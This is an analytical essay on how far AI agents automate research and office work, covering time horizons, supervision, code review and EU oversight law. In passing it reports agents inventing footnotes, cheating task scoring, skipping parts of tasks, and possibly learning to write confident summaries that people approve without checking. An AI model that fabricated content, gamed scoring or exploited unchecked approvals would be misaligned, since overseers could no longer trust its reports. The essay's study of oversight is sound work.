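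An agent's running time doesn't measure how much human labour it replaces, so it can't be used to show that agents now do three-quarters of the research. In the 40-hour project, the agent ran for 30 hours and the analyst worked for 4, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. A faster agent that produced the same report in 6 hours would replace just as much of her labour, but the ratio would fall to 1.5 to 1. The ratio would rise to 15 to 1 if an agent ran for 60 hours, even if it replaced none of her labour because she had to throw its report away.

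Agents also spend some of their running time on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though it notes that its computing power has also grown a lot. Use also varies widely between researchers. At public prices, the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000, so a minority of heavy users may account for much of the total.

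OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort what the agents wrote, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. That fits the company's statement that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But a research plan may take one page and the code to carry it out thousands of lines, so plans would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning.

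The post's best evidence that agents have replaced human labour is a drop in requests for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run report falling attendance this year, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other channel where the questions have moved. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it concerns work that people used to do and now do less of.

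### What an intervention contains

OpenAI also used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. Yet humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group.

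This figure doesn't measure how long the interventions took. Pasting in a missing password counts as one intervention, and so does spending two hours working out why an experiment is flawed. The figure also excludes other supervision. In the 40-hour project, the hour of re-prompting would count as intervention but the 3 hours of specifying and checking would not, so a task with no interventions may still have taken a lot of human work. It leaves out failed tasks too, so if a researcher corrected an agent five times, gave up and did the job by hand, none of that work is counted.

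Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a better idea of what people contribute when they step in. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally. Users changed their request in only 5%.

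A user who interrupts to correct the method is doing part of the work, while one who changes the request is acting as a client. The largest category combines corrections with added context, and that context may be only a fact that Claude had no way of knowing. Still, if these labels are roughly right, users interrupt far more often to help with the solution than to restate what they want.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for input, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of the stops in a similar sample, it offered the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Users may need real expertise to choose between approaches, but not to provide a password.

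A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They did this with only about four prompts in a typical session, each of which set off around ten actions by Claude.

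Those few prompts seem to matter. The study compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, using Claude's ratings of how much each user knew about the task. Novices had a success confirmed by the records in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5 to 7% of the others. Part of this difference may come from the method, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and judged expertise partly by how precisely users phrased their instructions and what they asked it to verify. The study also covers only sessions in which a person and Claude took turns, so it leaves out the substantial amount of work that Claude Code does non-interactively, where human input is probably smallest.

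### Two research projects with almost no supervision

An experimenter can find out what human hours contribute by leaving most of them out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

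An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper. It had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what it wrote as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked data, badly motivated experiments and conclusions that did not follow. In the second project, for example, the agent tried a few ways to detect the change in data, failed each time, and concluded that no such method could work.

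People did more than supply the question. Before the runs, they set the budgets, provided accounts and passwords, and improved the agents' general instructions after two trial runs. During the runs, they fixed a bug in the software around the model that kept crashing its sessions. They also granted a 24-hour extension after the agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". They then asked for a rewrite because the papers were very hard to read, and finally graded them. Only formulating the question was clearly research, and the original authors were careful not to hint at promising approaches.

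This is close to a removal test in which the analyst writes the brief and leaves. People spent very little time on the projects during the six days compared with the months the original researchers had spent. Judged by human hours alone, the projects would look almost fully automated, but neither produced the result anyone wanted. A low count of human hours is evidence of automation only if someone would accept the work.

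Kirgis and colleagues didn't test how much supervision would have been needed to rescue the papers. The agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the faults that the experts later raised, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents treated them all as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. It might have been enough for a supervisor to spend an hour each day telling the agents which criticisms to take seriously. Or the supervisor might have had to come up with a new approach, in which case a human would have done most of the thinking.

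Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But they saw most of the same failures when they reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

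### Forty comments on one article

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a writer there tried to hand over three pieces of ordinary work to AI in February 2026. The writer spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, and none produced anything usable.

Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data. The human writer gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, but still found so many small errors that starting again seemed easier. Supervision didn't reduce the human work in that case, because a person would still have to write the article after giving all that feedback.

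The third job was to copy a finished article onto two websites, which takes the writer about two hours. An agent copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes. The writer watched in alarm as its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that someone has to watch saves human time only if it works faster than the person would, and this one was very slow.

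The failures are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because one person was using early-2026 models without much preparation. The article's standard for success is still useful. Its forecast of when AI will write such an article on its "first try" allows for two rounds of comments from staff, because human writers get comments from colleagues too. As with the time spent on a brief, comments that a person's draft would have received anyway don't count as extra work caused by using the agent.

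### Felt time and measured time

Few of these sources timed people at work, and METR found that developers' own estimates of how much AI had sped them up could be quite unreliable. In its early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. That time included any prompting and checking.

The result is now out of date. In a follow-up with AI from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. The ranges around both estimates include no change, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The true saving was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. METR (2026) therefore describes this kind of trial as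 unreliable now and is looking for other methods.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed, particularly if people spend the time they save on less important things. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

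These studies mostly concern people who use AI in their own work, rather than agents that work alone for days. But the analyst could misjudge her time in the same way. She might remember the 4 hours she spent on the brief, the re-prompting and the final check, but forget the many times she looked to see whether the agent had finished. If the firm wants to know how much human work is left, it should time her rather than rely on her memory.

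### Twice the output and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues suggest reading their results as an upper bound.

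Output per active developer rose from 21.2 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46, though some other methods give smaller effects. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

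By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. If developers' hours had stayed the same, 1.46 times the output would mean about a third less human time per change, and even 2.09 times would mean only about half less. These figures are rough, because the changes also got larger and developers spend time on meetings and design as well. Still, both reductions are far smaller than the 90% saving in the 40-hour project, where AI "wrote" the same share of the work.

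The number of changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's rounded shares to that growth, starting from 100 changes.

| What a human reviewer did | Changes before | Changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
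| Total | 100 | 310 |

Humans did more reviews than before, even counting only those with comments. But the share of changes that received a human review with comments fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month, while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. Automated review made up for much of the decline, rising from about 19% of changes to 84%.

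The lighter review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years.

### Approval without checking

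A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make unread approvals more likely. Agents ask for permission repeatedly and produce plans and logs faster than anyone can read them, so users tire and stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that users approve without checking.

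Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws partly on self-reports and early studies. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a document, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code give the objection some support. By default, users have to approve each action. New users let Claude act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals would make new users look like the more careful supervisors,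 even though clicking "yes" to every step causes approval fatigue. But the data don't show how closely experienced users watch the turns they don't interrupt.

Studies of code review elsewhere have had mixed results. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may have checked the code themselves before submitting it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people, although projects accepted the agents' changes faster. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes at their company drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer.

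The number of review comments may depend more on how much code there is than on who wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined changes at 224 organisations. Human reviewers usually reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI, as one would expect if reviewers had the same number of hours for much more code.

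When someone approves an AI system's work without checking it, the firm pays for their time, but the approval is hardly cognitive labour if the work would have come out the same without it. People who call supervised work only partly automated can't give supervision as their reason here, because nobody is supervising the work. They could still say that the approver takes responsibility for the result, but that is a different service from checking it.

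A fall in human hours doesn't necessarily mean that more of the work is automated. Suppose the analyst starts approving each of the agent's reports after 2 minutes instead of checking it for 2 hours. Her time per project falls from 4 hours to just over 2, and a measure based on hours would put automation at 95% instead of 90%, even though no machine has taken over the checking. If the agent's reports are reliable, the firm has stopped paying for unnecessary checks. If they aren't, it has dropped a necessary part of the project and will discover the consequences later. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review took over at least some of the checking that people no longer did, so that case lies somewhere between automating the checking and dropping it.

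Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether the supervisor is really checking it. If the analyst caught 9 of 10 serious errors in 2 minutes each, her quick approvals would be useful checks, and she would have been spending far too long on each report before. If she caught only 1, the firm would know that she was approving reports without properly checking them. They also suggest recording whether people take longer over more complex work. They warn that both methods are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate its staff instead of helping them check better.

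## What full automation of a long project would require

Suppose the mail-order firm wanted the agent to produce the whole report on why customers leave, with no help from the analyst. The agent would have to do the work that now takes her 4 hours, and do it well enough for the directors to act on the report without anyone checking it first.

### What holds the tasks together

The agent would start from an unclear question. "Why do customers leave?" doesn't specify whether someone who closes one account and opens another has left, or whether the directors want the most common reason or the one they can act on. The analyst can usually guess because she knows the firm. Anthropic says that beginners on its own staff fix faults that someone else has specified, more experienced people receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The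 company says Claude can now find the method, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

The agent then has to divide the project into tasks whose results fit together. If one part of the work counts lost customers and another counts closed accounts, comparing them will be wrong even if both counts are correct. Work done in the twenty-fifth hour also has to be consistent with decisions made in the second. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats this need for context as part of what makes a task long. It counts a thousand separate 1-hour maths problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. It counts debugging a complex system as a long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

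Choosing the next step depends on noticing errors and working out where they lie. When the evidence doesn't support the courier explanation, the explanation, the data or the agent's own code may be wrong, and each calls for a different next step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for a single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the accompanying paper, attributes agents' progress up to then mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

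At the end, the agent has to compare the whole report with the original question, because a report can answer the wrong question even if every table in it is correct. The agent also has to know when to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, who has tried to automate research projects at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found agents weak at this in early 2026. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. On bigger projects, agents tended to stop before trying any serious improvements, and he had to prompt them to keep going.

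### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete. Most of the test tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR makes them self-contained and clearly specified so that a program can score the result.

To find out how long a task is, METR usually pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and where METR has no reliable times it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

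p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, T is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of T at which p is one half. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

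METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range around this estimate as 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May with an estimate of "at least" 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

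METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November report on the new measurements, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for older models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new figures differed somewhat from the old ones but generally stayed within the earlier ranges.

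A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than the shorter ones, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extends the trend to 40-hour projects assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate.

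### Why a 50% success rate isn't enough

A firm can't leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR answers such objections by saying that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

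Horizons at different success rates are far apart, though their trends may be similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A curve through these two points has a b of about 0.58 and, by extrapolation, reaches 95% success only for tasks of about 2 minutes. METR says measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

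If horizons double every four months and the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 95% horizon about 29 months after. Marcus is right about the limits of a single 50% figure, but METR's trend still suggests that reliability on tasks of a given length will come later.

An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This affects how much a firm gains by letting the agent try again. Suppose the firm allows three attempts per task and can tell perfectly which attempts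 succeed. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the firm would get a good result on 87.5% of tasks. If instead the agent always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at a third, and has an independent 50% chance per attempt on the rest, the firm would get a good result on 62.5%.

### What clearly specified tasks leave out

METR says an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's work. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored all of their work instead of only what an algorithm could check.

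These tasks test much of what the mail-order firm's agent would have to do, including keeping track of earlier decisions and recovering from errors. But the instructions specify the goal, and a program checks the final result.

Agents may succeed much less often at real research than at METR's tasks of similar length. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate on tasks from its own research had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. By comparison, a model with a 16-hour horizon, whose success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, would succeed at about 73% of 3-hour tasks like METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

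The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and scoring all differ, but it suggests a large gap, in the direction METR's own caveats would lead us to expect. Calling the chart "wrong" seems too strong, since METR says it doesn't measure ordinary work. But it is fair to say that people are wrong to read the chart as a forecast of when agents will run whole projects.

OpenAI's figures also vary a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run models for users. If a project needed one task of each type and the results were independent, an agent would complete all three about 7% of the time.

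### Forty steps in a row

Small error rates add up in the same way. Suppose the firm's project has 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and any mistake spoils the report, the chance of a good report is 0.98^40, or about 45%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would have to cut its errors from 1 step in 50 to about 1 in 780.

Checking can make up for some of this. If the analyst checks only the finished report, always judges it correctly, and has the agent start again after each failure, the agent needs 2.2 attempts on average, or about 90 steps. If she checks after every 10 steps, the agent repeats only the last 10 after a failure and averages 49 steps, but she makes 4.9 checks on average instead of 2.2.

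| When she checks | Average steps by the agent | Average checks by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 90 | 2.2 |
| Every 20 steps | 60 | 3.0 |
| Every 10 steps | 49 | 4.9 |
| Every step | 41 | 41 |

The arrangement that saves her the most time depends on how long each check takes. If every check takes 2 hours, checking only at the end takes about 4½ hours of her time, and checking every 10 steps takes nearly 10. If checking a quarter of the project takes only half an hour, checking every 10 steps takes her about 2½ hours, which saves both her and the agent time compared with checking only at the end.

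Real checks aren't perfect. If she catches only 80% of the bad reports, about one in five of those she accepts will be wrong, because fewer than half of the agent's attempts are good. A second agent that took over her checks would also miss some bad reports, and probably more if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

Not every mistake ruins a project. An agent that gets 98% of steps right could still produce a good report 95% of the time if it found and repaired about 94% of its own errors. Recovering from errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them in a long project.

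### Where a person has to check

Demirer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain which steps firms give to AI. In their model, a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because leaving it with a person would split the chain and require another check.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to prompt and check. AI always succeeds at five of them and succeeds only 10% of the time at the other five. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes at least 30 minutes, because the worker does the hard steps by hand and has to prompt and check each easy step separately. If the five easy steps come first, the worker can prompt and check them together in 1 minute, and the job takes 26 minutes. Demirer and colleagues give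 the example of teaching. A lecturer can hand over most of the preparation in one block, but a tutor's preparation is mixed up with responding to the student.

Better AI may make little difference until it reaches a threshold, and then change how a firm organises the work. In the 40-step project, when the agent gets fewer than about 96.6% of steps right, checking halfway and again at the end takes less human time than checking only at the end, if every check takes equally long. A small improvement from 96% to 97% would therefore make the halfway check a waste of time.

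To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Claude with lists of the steps in each occupation. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other, and AI did a smaller share of the work in jobs where the suitable steps were scattered. This fits the model, but the order of the steps in each job came from GPT rather than from observing workers. The model also takes the steps as given, whereas an agent running a project alone would have to decide what the steps were.

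### Acceptable to a client or a manager

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, instead judges success by whether a reasonable client would accept the work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and human evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. That score is now a year old and newer agents would probably do better, so it is better evidence of how demanding the standard is than of what AI can do today.

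In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates using a more lenient standard. They selected more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET that involve at least some text and where AI seemed likely to save time. People with experience of each job gave over 17,000 ratings of AI responses, on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits.

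By this standard, success on tasks that take people 3 to 4 hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Task length made little difference. From a starting point of 60%, the success rate fell by only 7.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. On the curve for Opus 4.5 calculated from METR's figures, it would fall by about 32 points.

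Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide because AI improves at short and long tasks together instead of suddenly mastering tasks of a certain length. Their curve for all models gives a 51% chance of a usable result even on a 40-hour task, though only 21% if the manager wants superior work. But the chance of a usable result is only about 75% on a one-minute task, so someone would have to check even the smallest pieces of work.

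They estimate that if recent progress continues, AI will succeed at 80 to 95% of these tasks by 2029, and they describe this as a particularly fast scenario. Failure rates have been halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that rate, reducing failures from 35% to 1% would take roughly 12 to 16 years, although a trend measured over little more than a year can't support such a long forecast.

The two standards also cover different kinds of work. A freelance client often needs a set of files that work together, while the raters in the second study judged a response to a task that someone had already written out, and they didn't have to rely on it afterwards. A rater who didn't suspect an error might well have given a 7 to the analyst's draft with the wrong count of lost customers.

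### Work that a test can check

Agents can do far longer tasks when they can easily check the result themselves. Greenblatt estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, well-equipped agents had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected only about 4 times.

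He attributes the difference to testing. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat this many times. A poor early decision usually wastes some time but doesn't ruin the result, because a later test exposes it. If the agent recovers from errors well enough, there is no obvious limit to how long a task it could complete. Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers.

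Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. Both programs had low-quality code. Greenblatt reported the results himself and doesn't identify the projects, so nobody else can check them. But the results are consistent with the Bun port, which also relied on a thorough test suite.

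Even on these projects, the agents often set poor priorities. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice per day would help a good deal, although agents weren't very good at using advice. He also thinks their 90% horizon was much shorter than their 50% horizon, probably hours or days by the end of 2026 rather than months. So even if an agent can probably finish a project that would take a person a year, someone may still need to check whether it did.

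On an AI research task where progress was harder, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were mostly poor at finding good ideas and deciding how much effort each deserved. Greenblatt divides tasks into three kinds: those agents can check themselves, those developers can check during training but agents can't easily check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks the big drop in performance comes as soon as agents can't check their own work.

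If he is right, the mail-order project is harder to automate than a much larger software project. An agent can test whether its code runs and its totals add up, but it has no such test for whether it has found the real reason customers leave. The firm might find out only by changing courier and waiting to see whether fewer customers leave.

Greenblatt also estimated in the spring that the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. OpenAI's later figures suggest a larger gap, though they don't measure the same thing.

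### Choosing the next step

Agents already do very well at research when someone else has set the goal and chosen how to score the results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs 4 to 8 hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

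In another project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

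To see whether Claude could also direct research, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

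Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these results don't show that Claude chooses better than they do. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researchers' next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's decisions are strong, the best model would offer something better in roughly a quarter of all decisions. That could make it a very useful adviser, provided the researcher can tell which suggestions to follow, but it would not yet justify letting the model decide alone.

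The test also stops after one step. A suggestion can look good to a judge and still fail when someone tries it, and the judge came from the same family of models as those being tested. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone because all the models were tested on the same moments, but in each of those moments a person had made a poor choice.

Models showed a similar weakness in METR's November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models on such work is harder because their success cannot be checked automatically.

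Another METR experiment compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made it more than 20 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human work, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and no agent was as good value as a person on budgets above about $3,300. Two of the main human contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that replaced them would have to recognise such ideas early enough to spend its budget on better ones.

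Anthropic argues that this kind of judgement may matter less than people think, because major new ideas in AI are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The company also thinks judgement may improve as other abilities have. METR's study of the company found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

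Anthropic could test this more directly by letting a model continue without the researcher from each of the 256 moments, then having people judge the finished results without knowing who had led the work. The test would include the strong human decisions as well as the detours. It would also show whether a model that chose one good step could keep choosing good steps until it solved the problem, and then stop.

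## When humans stay for authority, liability or safety

The mail-order firm might keep the analyst even if the agent passed every test of its judgement and its reports were just as good without her. A lender might insist that a named person approve the figures, the directors might want someone to answer for mistakes, or the firm might not yet have enough evidence to trust the agent alone.

A person may stay on a task because the work would get worse without them, or because somebody wants or requires a person there however good the work would be otherwise. In the first case, the AI system lacks the capability to work alone, which developers can fix by building a better system. In the second, it lacks permission, which lawmakers, clients and employers may withhold however much the system improves.

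The four views disagree about a person who stays only because the agent lacks permission to work alone. Suppose a law required a qualified analyst to read every report, and in 200 reports she never had reason to change a word. Someone who counts all supervision as labour would call the projects partly automated, because the analyst spent hours on skilled reading. Someone who counts supervision only when it affects the result would call them fully automated. Someone who treats supervising as a new task would say that the agent has automated the analysis and the law has created a job of certifying reports. A rater using Epoch AI's scale would probably choose level 4, because the analyst approves the output, although level 5 would better describe what the agent can do.

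The removal test gives two answers. Without her, the agent would write the same 200 reports, but the firm couldn't lawfully use any of them. It is clearer to apply the test twice, once with the law in force and once as if it didn't apply. Here, removing her loses 100% of the usable reports in the first case and none in the second. If the second loss were 30%, the agent would still need her help even if the law were repealed.

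### What the law asks of the person

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and border control. Suppose the mail-order firm uses one to rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, as it stood in May 2026, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

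A manager who couldn't interpret the ranking would not satisfy these rules by signing it. But neither article fixes how many applications she must read or how long she must spend. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and the rules mostly protect her ability to intervene. A trained manager with the power to overrule the ranking might therefore approve it in a minute. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, although awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this problem as divided asymmetrically between developers and the organisations using their systems.

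The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Two people signing off without checking the match would not satisfy this rule.

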